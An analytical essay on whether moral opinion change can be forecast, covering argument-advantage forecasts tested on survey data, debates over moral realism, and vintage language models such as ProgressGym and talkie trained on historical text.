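The 2021 survey gave a better test. Before the new data came out, the researchers published their plan and success criterion and committed to forecasts for 102 opinions. The pandemic had delayed the survey from 2020 to 2021, so they increased each predicted change by half. The survey also moved from face-to-face interviews to the web, and its response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. The 2021 survey included 60 of the 102 questions.

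By the agreed criterion the forecast succeeded, because its error was smaller than that of a forecast of no change. The difference was 2.9 on the study's error measure (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 4.7), which corresponds to a fall in the typical error from about 5.7 points to 5.4. The method did no better than continuing past trends, which the researchers had expected over so short a period. Eriksson and colleagues call the group's forecasting success strong evidence that argument advantage plays a direct part in causing opinion change. A tie with past trends doesn't support so strong a claim, because anything that had been pushing opinion steadily in one direction would have kept the old trends going.

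The method got the direction of change right for 68 per cent of the 60 opinions, compared with 60 per cent for past trends. Strimling and colleagues compare this with the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve. Because American opinion had been moving in a liberal direction, a fairer baseline would predict that whichever opinion liberals favour will gain, at the same pace on every question. That forecast would use much of the same information as the method. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.80, across 35 policies, between a policy's argument advantage and how much more liberals support it than conservatives do. The 60 opinions also fall into 21 themes, and opinions on one theme tend to move together, so they provide far fewer than 60 independent tests.

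After seeing the results, the researchers removed 14 opinions connected with two events, the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. These opinions concerned police violence, the treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who advocate military rule. Without them, the method predicted the direction of change correctly for 76 per cent of opinions, clearly beat past trends, and explained 39 per cent of the variation in change, up from 13 per cent.

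This analysis was not part of the registered plan, and the researchers say so. Their reason is sensible, since a theory of slow trends can't predict a riot. But the method also did badly on the 14 excluded opinions. Its squared error on them, calculated back from the averages, was about 76, worse than the roughly 70 for a forecast of no change. Opinion on spanking children shifted by nearly 12 points, and that question stayed in because no event accounted for the shift. Sudden events will disturb some opinions in any three-year period, so a convincing test needs exclusion rules written before the data arrive.

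### Ninety-four societies

Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked whether the pattern holds outside the United States. They took 33 moral questions from two international survey programmes that together cover 94 societies, and estimated how fast opinion on each had changed worldwide. They then had 965 people in the United States and Greece rate the arguments. In their preregistered analysis, argument advantage correlated with the rate of change at 0.87 on 10 questions from one programme and 0.54 on 15 from the other. For all 33 questions, the correlation was 0.63. Souza's 2020 dissertation had found the same pattern in Brazilian polls.

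These surveys go back to the 1980s, and the researchers gathered the ratings afterwards, so the result is not a forecast. It does show that the pattern extends well beyond one country. But according to the published rates for all the data, opinion moved in the predicted direction on only 19 of the 33 questions. It moved the other way on 11, and on the other three either opinion did not move or neither side had an argument advantage. Most of the moves in the wrong direction were small. However, the odds of someone supporting equal rights for immigrants fell by about a fifth per decade, even though that position had one of the largest argument advantages, 0.47. Approval of parents beating their children also rose, although the arguments were against it.

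Of the 19 correctly predicted directions, 13 concern sex, marriage, abortion or the roles of men and women. A simpler hypothesis, that societies are growing more relaxed about sex and family life, would account for most of them. The study also does not show that harm, fairness and liberty arguments cause the changes in opinion. When the researchers scored opinions by loyalty, authority and purity arguments instead, the correlation with change was −0.65, as strong as the correlation for harm, fairness and liberty arguments but in the opposite direction. Opinions may gain support because they fit widely shared concerns, but the result would also be expected if opinions that depend on religion and tradition are losing support for some other reason.

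The theory makes one prediction that this rival doesn't obviously share, which is that opinion should move faster towards the favoured side in societies where people rely more heavily on harm and fairness relative to loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers found this effect across 48 societies, but only weakly (p = 0.029).

### The forecasts for 2022 and 2024

The registered forecasts run to 2030, and the survey's 2022 and 2024 results are available. Strimling and colleagues expected the argument method to predict better than past trends from 2022 onwards, so these years matter most for the theory. They do not seem to have published a score for the forecasts in either year. An undated Swedish brief from the Institute for Futures Studies, where they work, recommends the method to policymakers and marketers but reports only the 2021 test. The forecasts and the survey data are public,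 so anyone could do the scoring.

At least one reversal will count against the forecasts. In the General Social Survey, the share of people who say that same-sex relations are not wrong at all fell from 62 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2024. Starting from 57 per cent in 2018 and assuming an argument advantage of 0.25, the formula gives about 66 per cent for 2024, which is about 11 points too high. A forecast of no change from 2018 would have missed by 2 points. The researchers group the survey's answers in their own way, so their published figure may differ. Support for legal abortion, however, kept rising over the same years, as the theory predicts.

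Part of the fall may be due to the survey method, since Ghenis notes that the survey now runs mainly on the web, where people may be more candid about sensitive topics. But he also cites research that found support for gay and transgender rights falling on several measures, most sharply among Republicans and young people. The drop among young people is a problem for the theory, because Eriksson and colleagues assume that they discuss and change their opinions more than older people do, which should move them faster towards the favoured side.

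Because the formula gives each opinion a single constant drift, it can't forecast a reversal. It implies that any reversal is noise or the effect of a passing event, and that the old trend will resume. With an advantage of 0.25, it forecasts that acceptance will rise from 57 per cent in 2018 to about 73 per cent in 2030. If acceptance is still near 55 per cent then, it will be hard to attribute the shortfall to a passing event.

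### What persuades and what is right

If the forecasts for 2030 turn out to be accurate, the theory will have identified something that makes opinions spread, whether or not those opinions are correct. In an imaginary society where everyone accepted arguments about purity and only some people accepted arguments about fairness, the same equations would predict a steady drift towards opinions that purity supports. A conservative who thinks that loyalty and sanctity are real moral values can accept every forecast and still regard the trend as a long decline.

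An experiment shows that the arguments that persuade people can differ from those that any one political side would consider sound. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked Americans how much they agreed with nine positions, on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later the participants rated the positions again, some after reading a short argument for each. Of the participants, 375 passed the attention checks. Arguments about harm and fairness raised agreement by about 8 points compared with no argument, among liberals and conservatives alike. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuaded only conservatives.

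The nine positions included same-sex marriage and universal healthcare, but also a ban on pornography and the claim that cutting military funding would be a mistake. Jansson and Strimling could write a harm or fairness argument for each. On average, these arguments persuaded people whichever political side the position came from, but the results for single positions are too noisy to show that every argument worked. Strimling's *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, describes the asymmetry as a "built-in moral tilt" in public debate. The tilt affects which side wins, but the winning side can still have a bad case.

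One finding by Eriksson and colleagues seems more favourable to the idea that the trend leads towards truth. People who do better on a vocabulary test are more likely to hold the opinions with an argument advantage, and this effect is stronger when the advantage is larger (a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 policies). An ideal-observer theorist might take this as a sign that better reasoners approach the right answers. However, the effect is large among liberals and much weaker among conservatives. Verbal skill seems to help people see what their existing values imply, which would not bring people with different values to the same verdict. Having a large vocabulary is also very different from being informed and impartial, as an ideal observer must be.

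Predicting change is therefore different from predicting improvement. To predict improvement, a forecaster has to say which direction is better, and she can't learn that from the polls. Worldwide surveys show growing approval of parents who beat their children, so if she treats all change as improvement, she has to call that progress. If she counts only the changes she approves of, she is using her own opinions as the standard, and a successful forecast doesn't support them.

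The same applies to a learned moral concept. A language model could learn something like argument advantage from its training text. If it then correctly forecast the opinions of 2040, it might have learned only which arguments persuade people.

### Does convergence support moral realism?

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that moral change can nevertheless be evidence of moral truth. In 2016 he argued from the long history of liberalisation, by which he means growing respect for the equal worth and dignity of persons and growing opposition to needless violence and coercion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

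1. Over the past few centuries, moral opinion has moved in a liberal direction on many questions, including slavery, torture, war, and the status of women and racial minorities.
2. The movement has occurred in many societies, and it has lasted despite serious setbacks.
3. If there are objective moral truths that people can grasp by intuition, and if these truths are liberal, we would expect something like this as people gradually overcome bias and self-interest.
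4. Explanations without moral truth do worse. Human genes have changed too little in this time to explain the shift, and natural selection would in any case favour partiality towards one's own group. Explanations that appeal to culture have to say why culture changed in this direction.
5. So the history of moral opinion is evidence for moral realism.

Huemer's argument resembles the no-miracles argument, but it relies on convergence instead of novel prediction. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the moral views of so many societies had moved in the same direction with no moral truth to guide them.

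Jeroen Hopster replied in 2020 that antirealists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of human attitudes, can explain the history better. They can point to several processes that don't require anyone to perceive a moral truth. People learn their values from those around them, and trade and technology have made societies more alike. People also draw lessons from disasters such as the world wars, and they try to make their judgments consistent, so someone who condemns one form of discrimination comes under pressure to condemn another. Moral norms also help people cooperate, and large societies in contact with one another need norms that strangers can share.

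Each workable explanation on Hopster's side makes convergence less surprising even if there is no moral truth, which weakens Huemer's evidence. Moral argument theory supplies another explanation, with the advantage that it is precise enough to make forecasts about particular questions that could turn out wrong. Its record so far is modest, but Huemer's argument makes no such forecasts.

Huemer could answer that the theory assumes what most needs explaining, which is that nearly everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty. A realist can say that people share these concerns because they perceive real reasons. A plainer explanation is that everyone can be hurt, cheated or coerced, so arguments against these things make sense to any listener. Arguments from loyalty or sanctity usually depend on a particular nation or religion and lose their force with outsiders. In a society where people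 of many backgrounds have to persuade one another, the arguments that apply to everyone will win more often. An ideal-observer theorist may find this encouraging, since an impartial judge would use arguments that work from every point of view. But her view rests on her theory of what moral truth is, and convergence is no evidence for that theory.

Timing is also a difficulty for the realist, because people have had moral intuitions for as long as they have had moral opinions, but most of the change Huemer describes happened in a few centuries. He can say that bias held intuition back, and that setbacks such as fascism were periods when bias returned. Without an independent way to measure bias, that reply has the same weakness as leaving out 14 opinions after seeing the results.

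The two accounts do disagree about cases where the most widely accepted arguments favour a mistaken opinion. Moral argument theory predicts that the opinion will keep spreading, whereas Huemer's realism gives some reason to expect that people will eventually recognise the mistake. To find such a case, researchers would first need to know, without relying on current or later opinion, that the opinion was mistaken.

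## Testing whether models trained on old texts anticipate later moral change

The Swedish group's forecasts run to 2030, and the polls behind them go back only to 1972. Written text goes back much further, so researchers could train a language model only on text from before, say, 1900, find its moral concept, and check whether the concept already favoured judgments that became common later. They would not have to wait for the answers, because they know roughly what people thought in 1950 and 2000.

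A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Its moral judgments should mostly match those of its period. For example, if many writers in its training text think women should not vote, its answers will tend to say the same. The model would anticipate moral change if its moral concept departed from the opinions in its training text in the direction that opinion later moved.

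### Bentham's essay

People have occasionally anticipated later moral change. Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should stop punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He held that an act is bad only if it causes more pain than pleasure. He reasoned that the partners consent, so neither is injured, and that nobody else has reason to feel less safe. Other writers had claimed that the practice weakened men and reduced the population. Bentham answered the first claim by pointing to the soldiers of ancient Greece and Rome, and the second by saying that a state so worried about population ought to start by punishing monks for their celibacy. He concluded that people wanted the punishment mainly because the act disgusted them.

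Bentham never published the essay, which first appeared in print in 1978. England hanged men for having sex with men until 1835, and Parliament did not legalise sex between men in private until 1967. Bentham took a principle that fitted cases everyone agreed on, applied it to a case where nearly everyone disagreed with him, and accepted its conclusion. A vintage model would have to do something similar to anticipate later moral change.

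The essay is much weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, though. We discuss it because later opinion came to agree with Bentham, but opinion went against some of his other proposals. He defended torture in a few circumstances, spent years promoting a prison in which an unseen inspector could watch every inmate, and wanted to confine beggars in privately run workhouses. A fair assessment of his foresight would include all of these. It would also include his contemporaries, because if 1,000 of them had taken sides on ten disputed questions by tossing a coin, about one would have matched later opinion on all ten.

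Researchers testing a model trained on old texts should choose the model, the method for extracting its moral concept and the list of issues before they see any verdicts. The list should include issues on which opinion barely changed or reversed. Gallup found that 42 per cent of Americans supported the death penalty for murder in 1966 and 80 per cent in 1994, so a model trained on texts up to 1930 that opposed it would appear to have anticipated opinion in 1966 but not in 1994. The list should also include compulsory sterilisation. Many educated Americans favoured it in the 1920s and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1927, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected it to spread.

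### One model for each century

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a framework for predicting moral change from historical text. They worry that AI systems trained on present-day preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes, and they want training methods that anticipate moral progress. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English, and made two models for each of nine centuries, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. These models stand in for the people of each century.

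To compare centuries, they gave each model 5,104 multiple-choice questions. Some describe dilemmas, such as whether a student who missed an assignment should invent a family tragedy. Others ask whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself, or how to interpret a discovery about the origin of the universe. Each question counts towards one or more of 19 value dimensions, which cover basic moral rules, social morality, the considerations a person weighs, and general outlook on the world. Each model gets 19 scores, one for each dimension.

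The similarity between two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Because none of the numbers can be negative, models that differ substantially can still have a high similarity. If one model scores 0.8 on loyalty and 0.6 on fairness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8, their priorities are reversed but their cosine is 0.96.

The forecasting method is simple extrapolation. It codes the preferred answer to each question in each century as +1 or −1. Subtracting each century's number from the next gives first differences, and subtracting each first difference from the next gives second differences. The method assumes that differences of a chosen order will be zero from now on. If second differences are zero, the preference keeps changing by the same amount, so −1 in the eighteenth century and +1 in the nineteenth become +3 in the twentieth and +5 in the twenty-first. When the number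 is above 1, the training program repeats the question that many times, up to five.

The researchers then trained an AI model, century by century, either on the current century's preferences or on the extrapolated ones. They used two common methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second network to score answers as people would, then adjusts the model towards high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model towards the preferred answers without a second network. In each case the model either built on the previous century's training or started afresh.

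The forecasting benchmark, PG-Predict, rewards similarity to later centuries. Suppose a trained model's similarity to three successive centuries is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For each century, the benchmark takes the highest similarity from that century onwards, then adds these values to get 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. If the similarities were in the opposite order, the total would be 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. Qiu and colleagues give the maximum score for the full benchmark as 45.

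| Preferences used in training | RLHF, building on the last century | RLHF, fresh start | DPO, building on the last century | DPO, fresh start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current century | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Extrapolated one century, first order | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Extrapolated two centuries, second order | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

With RLHF, the best extrapolation scores 29.5, compared with 23.3 for the best result from following the current century. With DPO, following the current century does better than either extrapolation and has the highest score in the table for predicting later centuries, although it involves no forecasting.

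The RLHF scores are hard to interpret because training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to answer questions, and those rounds scored zero. The second row is also puzzling. The main text's rule for first-order extrapolation sets first differences to zero, which means nothing changes, so the method should be the same as following the current century. A theorem in the paper's appendix instead treats first order as a straight line through the last two centuries. If the program follows the main text's rule, the gap between 16.8 and 27.2 is just noise between two runs of the same method.

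Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They ran the benchmark only on the smaller models, and they say their century models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. They also point out that the mix of sources changes from century to century, so an apparent moral shift may only reflect a different kind of document. More important for foresight, they note that new moral concepts seem to have driven much of history's moral change, and that extrapolating the answers to a fixed set of questions can't produce one.

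### Why later centuries look like progress

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. But their benchmark scores closeness to later centuries as progress, so the latest values are the best by definition. Like the polls, it measures change, which may not be improvement.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, explains why this is easy to miss. People who accept the main moral views of their own time will naturally find those views closer to the truth than earlier ones, as a Spartan warrior would have with Spartan values. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine a culture's values as 26 numbers between −1 and +1, each measuring something like how highly the culture prizes racial equality or sexual purity. On one theory the numbers wander at random, and on another they tend over long periods towards the morally correct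 settings.

Random change in values can look like progress to the people living at the end of it. Suppose each value takes one random step a century, and ignore the limits at −1 and +1. The average squared distance between two centuries is then proportional to the number of steps between them. Measured from the twenty-first century, it is 8 units for the thirteenth, 7 for the fourteenth, and only 1 for the twentieth, so values appear to have moved steadily toward ours. Someone in the thirteenth century who could look forward would see values moving steadily away from the ones they thought were right.

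In the century models, similarity in general outlook mostly falls as the gap between centuries grows. Both moral direction and drift would predict this, so it doesn't show which is true. Schwitzgebel proposes looking at many cultures over centuries or millennia. If there is a moral direction, cultures should tend to return to certain values after straying from them, and cultures that start far away should move towards them. Drift would produce neither pattern. A mostly English record of nine centuries gives only one path through history, which isn't enough to tell a trend from a long random run.

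If a model trained on old texts predicted later moral opinion, that would be evidence against the view that moral change is pure drift. But Hopster's alternatives to moral truth, such as growing trade, could still explain the direction of the change.

### Models that had already read about the future

A more basic problem is that none of the models in ProgressGym was trained only on old texts. All 18 began as Llama 3, which Meta had trained on an enormous amount of modern text. Further training on thirteenth-century documents, for example, did not remove what Llama 3 had already learned. So if the eighteenth-century model leans towards twentieth-century values, those values may come from Llama 3's original training.

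The published samples show signs of this. When a user asked the large thirteenth-century model about God and the king, it answered that in many monarchies people often see the king as God's representative on earth. This reads like a modern encyclopedia entry because it describes monarchies from the outside. Preparing the texts added more modern influence. A modern language model cleaned them and translated older English into modern English, and a passage dated 1491 now reads like a recent church leaflet. One text dated 1269 is an English edition of *The Lady Poverty*, a Franciscan allegory, and includes a transcriber's note about how the file marks italics.

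The shared starting point also affects the scoring, because the models that supply the correct answers for later centuries came from Llama 3, as the forecaster did. Qiu and colleagues found that similarity on moral foundations stayed high across all nine centuries, and suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. That may be true, but nine lightly revised versions of one modern model would probably give the same result either way.

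Adapting a modern model to imitate the past takes less compute than training a new one only on old texts, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes giving modern models passages of period prose to continue, then judging the results with a program trained to date texts. It concludes that further training on period text might eventually be one part of a method for representing other vantage points. Imitating period style is also easier than removing knowledge of later events. A model can write perfect Victorian prose and still know that the campaign for women's votes succeeded.

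### Talkie

The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text. *Vintage Large Language Models* describes models whose training data stops at 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD, with less data and more difficulty the further back they go. It adds that no such model can be entirely free of leakage, because what happens later affects the data we have about the past. Bentham's essay, for example, dates from about 1785, so it belongs in an eighteenth-century collection. But an editor printed it in 1978, when readers had become interested in its subject, while many manuscripts by people who disagreed with him remain unpublished. A collection of old writing assembled today may therefore contain too many people who agreed with us.

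Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. In *Introducing talkie*, they describe it as the largest vintage model they knew of in April 2026. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on text from the web. Talkie does worse than the twin on standard tests, even after they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, but it comes close on language understanding and arithmetic.

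Levine and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how well talkie anticipates events. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature, dated from the 1840s to the 2000s, and calculated how surprising each was to the model. They measured surprise in bits per byte, where a byte is about one letter. A letter has a surprise of one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and two bits if the model gave it a quarter. A rise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per letter adds 20 bits to a description of 100 letters, which makes the description about a million times less probable.

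Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that the cutoff is real, but it is only weak evidence about foresight and no evidence about morality. An event can be surprising because nobody expected it or because its description contains a name, such as Sputnik, that is absent from the training data. A moral version of the test could compare the model's surprise at two sentences that differ only in the verdict, such as "It is right for a married woman to take paid work" and the same sentence with "wrong", so that the effect of unfamiliar words would cancel out.

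Some later knowledge got into talkie's training texts. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list New Deal laws, and the larger version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues filtered the collection with a program that looks for short strings of words that don't fit the period. The filter will catch "transistor" more easily than a later moral opinion. For example, a 1965 preface that deplores a novelist's attitude to his servants may contain no word that was unknown in 1930.

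Talkie's conversational training is another source of modern influence. The first stage used only old material, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from the AI company Anthropic, judged how well talkie's replies followed instructions, and the last used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. Levine and colleagues say that this inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this training, the smaller version wrote in the style of online lists. A judge that prefers modern formatting may also prefer modern attitudes, so any moral test should use the base model, which had none of this training.

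Other groups have built vintage models with earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM and suggests giving it descriptions of "future" events to see how it responds. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model intended for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs. A Chinese model could be especially useful because it would give researchers a second history of moral change to test against. Foot-binding was widespread in 1840 and had almost vanished a century later, so researchers could ask whether a moral concept learned from earlier texts already counted against it.

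### Talkie's moral verdicts and the polls

The closest anyone has come to checking talkie's moral opinions against the historical record is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), although its purpose was to test whether talking to a model from 1930 would change people's belief that morality has declined. The experiment used 12 moral questions that made sense both then and now, chosen from a pool of about 420. Eight came from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey. The topics include contraception, interracial marriage, spanking and the death penalty.

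They turned each question into an unfinished sentence. The 1936 question about a married woman earning money when her husband could support her became a statement that this is "blank", and talkie filled the blank with a one-word judgment, followed by a reason. The researchers drew 25 answers for each sentence and generally counted the most common side as talkie's answer. Its answers described the death penalty for murder as justifiable and racial differences as "hostile to harmony in marriage".

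On five of the eight Gallup questions, talkie's answer matched public opinion. Guessing would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time. The researchers also give the count without abortion, because the poll question was about a specific case and the sentence given to talkie was not. That leaves five matches out of seven, and guessing would do at least that well 23 per cent of the time. Such small numbers hardly show that talkie reflects the opinions of its own period, let alone those of a later one.

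Gallup began polling in 1935, so all the polls are later than talkie's text, and Gallup first asked some of the questions in the pool as late as 1969. The five matches are not enough to show that talkie forecast later opinion, because a model with no foresight would also match a 1936 poll if opinion hadn't changed since 1930. To detect foresight, researchers need to know what people thought in the model's period, how the model answers, and what people thought later. They don't have the polls to show what people thought in 1930. Yakura and colleagues accordingly treat the matches only as evidence about the model's "voice" and don't claim that it predicted anything.

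GPT-5.5, the current model in the same experiment, can serve as a rough guide to later opinion. It and talkie took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions, which gives no sign that talkie anticipated today's views. This evidence is also weak. The researchers sought out disputed topics, and picked the General Social Survey candidates partly because opinion on them had changed a lot. GPT-5.5 also often declined to take a side, so they made it choose one.

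It is also unclear which version of talkie they tested. One appendix says the experiment used the version with conversational training, but another says the historical model had no such training and could not follow instructions. If they used the trained version, Claude's preferences may have shaped the verdicts.

### A test of moral foresight

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether a vintage model's moral concept anticipates later moral opinion. Ghenis asks a related question, whether language models can forecast answers to the General Social Survey, which began long after talkie's training text ends. Most of what such a test needs now exists, since talkie's weights are public and it has a modern twin.

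A test could begin by training a probe on the base model's activations. The labels would have to come from sources of the period, such as criminal codes, sermons and advice columns, because labels from present-day raters would build present-day opinions into the probe. The training cases would be ones on which those sources agree, such as theft, perjury and cruelty to children, and would exclude every disputed topic on the test list. Researchers would then run the probe on those disputed topics and compare its classifications with the way the model completes sentences about them.

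The completions should mostly repeat the opinions of the time, so the interesting cases would be those where the probe's classifications differ from them. If the completions condemn interracial marriage but the probe classes it with harmless acts, the model's general concept conflicts with its period's opinion on that topic, as Bentham's principle conflicted with the opinions around him. The researchers could then count how often later opinion matched the probe's classification. Running the same probe on the modern twin would test whether the method works at all, and a control probe for good manners would test whether any concept that becomes more permissive would predict later opinion equally well.

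Yakura and colleagues suggest training a series of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000. A single success by a model with a 1930 cutoff could be luck. If the models with cutoffs of 1900, 1920 and 1940 each leaned towards the opinions of the following decades, luck would be a much worse explanation, and a leak could explain the results only if it had affected every model. They also suggest training a model on one person's writings up to a certain date and testing it on the later ones. That would suit someone like Bentham, provided the researchers chose the person before looking at how their views turned out.

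A good result would not rule out the judgment hypothesis. Text from before 1931 includes John Stuart Mill on the equality of women, Havelock Ellis on homosexuality, and decades of Black newspapers on segregation and lynching. So talkie could have learned the opinions that later prevailed from people who already held them, and its concept might favour those opinions because the arguments for them fitted what everyone else accepted. The result would be stronger evidence if the model got an issue right on which its text contains no dissenters, but such issues are hard to find because someone has usually objected.

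### Forecasts that change opinion

Unlike Le Verrier's calculation of Neptune's position, a moral forecast can affect what it predicts, especially if it comes from a system that millions of people consult.

Suppose half the population accepts some practice, and that share would stay the same without outside influence. A widely used model wrongly forecasts 60 per cent acceptance, and its advice favours the practice. If acceptance moves each year by a tenth of the remaining distance towards the forecast, it will reach about 56.5 per cent after ten years. The model's forecast is then off by 3.5 points and a forecast of no change is off by 6.5, so the model beats the baseline, even though the baseline would have been exactly right without the model's influence. The model can also move opinion away from its forecast if people resent its advice.

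There is some evidence that models can change people's opinions. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views. Yakura and colleagues found a milder effect, on beliefs about the past. After about 20 minutes with talkie, participants' average rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. It fell much less among those who talked to GPT-5.5. Participants gave little sign of reconsidering their own values.

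Another benchmark in ProgressGym, PG-Coevolve, simulates the feedback. In each round, the program trains a model of the population on answers from the next century's model, which represents the ordinary course of history, and then on answers from the AI. The score again measures closeness to later centuries. The best score was 39.0 for extrapolating two centuries ahead and 38.6 for following the current century. RLHF with extrapolation broke the models and produced no score. So the simulation gives almost no evidence that an AI trained on forecasts would help people progress faster than one trained on current opinion.

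It also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is the AI's influence on the people it learns from. In the published pseudocode, the AI always learns its preferences from the historical model of each century, which the AI has never influenced. Qiu and colleagues argue that extrapolation avoids entrenching current values because it predicts what people would have thought without the AI. A real developer has no record of that after the first release, because the people who supply the preferences have been using the AI. The next forecast then extends a trend that the last one helped to create.

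Vintage models avoid this difficulty, because nothing talkie produces now can alter what people thought in 1970. To forecast future opinion, researchers could seal the predictions and keep the model out of public use until the survey is over. If the model is already in use, they could randomly choose who gets access and score the forecast only on people without it. Even those people will read articles by the model's users and talk to friends who have used it, so the separation will never be complete.

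## Predicting facts that are not moral judgments

A physicist can check a thermometer by seeing whether ice melts in the room, which is a better test than taking more thermometer readings. A learned moral concept could be tested in a similar way if it predicted events that are not moral judgments, such as strikes, desertions or illness. A vintage model that anticipated every change in moral opinion since 1930 would still have predicted only what people came to think. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether moral facts help to cause events such as strikes, desertions or illness, and Peter Railton described a mechanism specific enough to make a prediction from.

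### Harman's proton and Sturgeon's reply

In *Ethics and observation* (1977), Gilbert Harman accepts that we can test moral principles against cases. For example, a doctor who can save either one badly injured patient or five others should save the five, which supports the principle that it is always better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse. But the principle fails when the only way to save five patients is to cut up a healthy man for his organs. Harman also accepts that people can simply see that an act is wrong, as when someone rounds a corner and finds youths setting fire to a cat. Seeing this requires having certain concepts, as does seeing that the animal is a cat.

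Harman argues that ethics and science differ in what explains an observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain this thought, we need both her training and the proton that caused the trail. If her training alone explained the thought, the thought would not be evidence for protons. To explain why the passer-by thought "That's wrong", we need only the fire, the cat and his moral upbringing. Whether the act really was wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation.

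Harman considers the possibility that the youths burned the cat because doing so was wrong. He replies that their belief that it was wrong would explain the act, whether or not the belief was true. He also argues that although nobody can see the number 12, mathematics gets indirect support because physicists use it to explain what they do see. He thinks moral principles get no such support.

The argument applies clearly to a trained model. When a classifier labels the burning of the cat as wrong, its training text, labels and weights completely explain the output. Harman still accepted moral facts that depend on people's own aims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Does either moral realism or moral anti-realism explain the phenomena better*. He challenged anyone who believes in moral facts to explain how those facts relate to the non-moral facts that already seem to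 explain everything.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that we explain events by moral facts all the time. We say that Hitler gave his orders because he was depraved, or that people overthrew a regime because it was unjust. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* describe another of his examples, the movement against slavery. Slavery is ancient, but organised opposition arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, chiefly in the English- and French-speaking world. One explanation is that slavery in the British and French colonies in America was worse than earlier kinds.

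Sturgeon's test of relevance is that if an assumption is irrelevant to a fact, the fact would still have been true had the assumption been false (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009). Hitler would presumably not have given the same orders if he had not been depraved. Burning the cat could have been acceptable only if something else had been different, such as the "cat" being a stuffed toy, and then the passer-by would not have condemned it. This relies on supervenience, the principle that two situations can't differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way.

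Sturgeon's counterfactual test is too easy to pass. If a car's speedometer had not shown 140, the car would not have skidded off the road, because it would have been going more slowly, but the speedometer reading didn't cause the skid. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, complains that the debate has concentrated on whether moral facts are relevant to an explanation, when realism requires them to be part of the best one. Prediction is a stricter test, because someone who knows the car's speed can't predict the skid any better by also reading the speedometer.

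### Railton's mechanism

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) begins with a person's objective interests, which are roughly what a fully informed version of that person would want him to want. In one example, Lonnie, a sick traveller, craves milk but is dehydrated and would do better with clear liquids. If he happens to drink some and feels better, he may come to want them. His wants would then have moved towards his interests, although he never learned why the liquids helped.

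Railton then defines moral rightness as what people would rationally approve if they counted everyone's interests equally and had full and vivid information. He calls this standard social rationality. His mechanism works as follows:

1. A social arrangement discounts the interests of some group, for example by giving its members the hardest work and no say in the rules.
2. The group's unmet interests create a potential for discontent.
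3. Events release that potential. Members have experiences that bring their wants closer to their interests, the authorities' power to repress them weakens, or they gain resources and see that change is possible.
4. The discontent puts pressure on the society to give the group's interests more weight.
5. If the pressure succeeds, the society's norms move closer to social rationality, much as Lonnie's wants moved closer to his interests.

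Railton cites rebellions against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining. He adds that unrest often starts when authorities deny a group something it has customarily had, so the protesters may only want the old arrangement back.

He answers Harman's point about belief by imagining a society that all its members believe to be just. If it nevertheless discounts some people's interests, he expects alienation, low morale and weakening authority to appear before anyone calls it unjust. These troubles would help to explain why opinion later changed, so beliefs about injustice can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could check the theory's prediction about timing.

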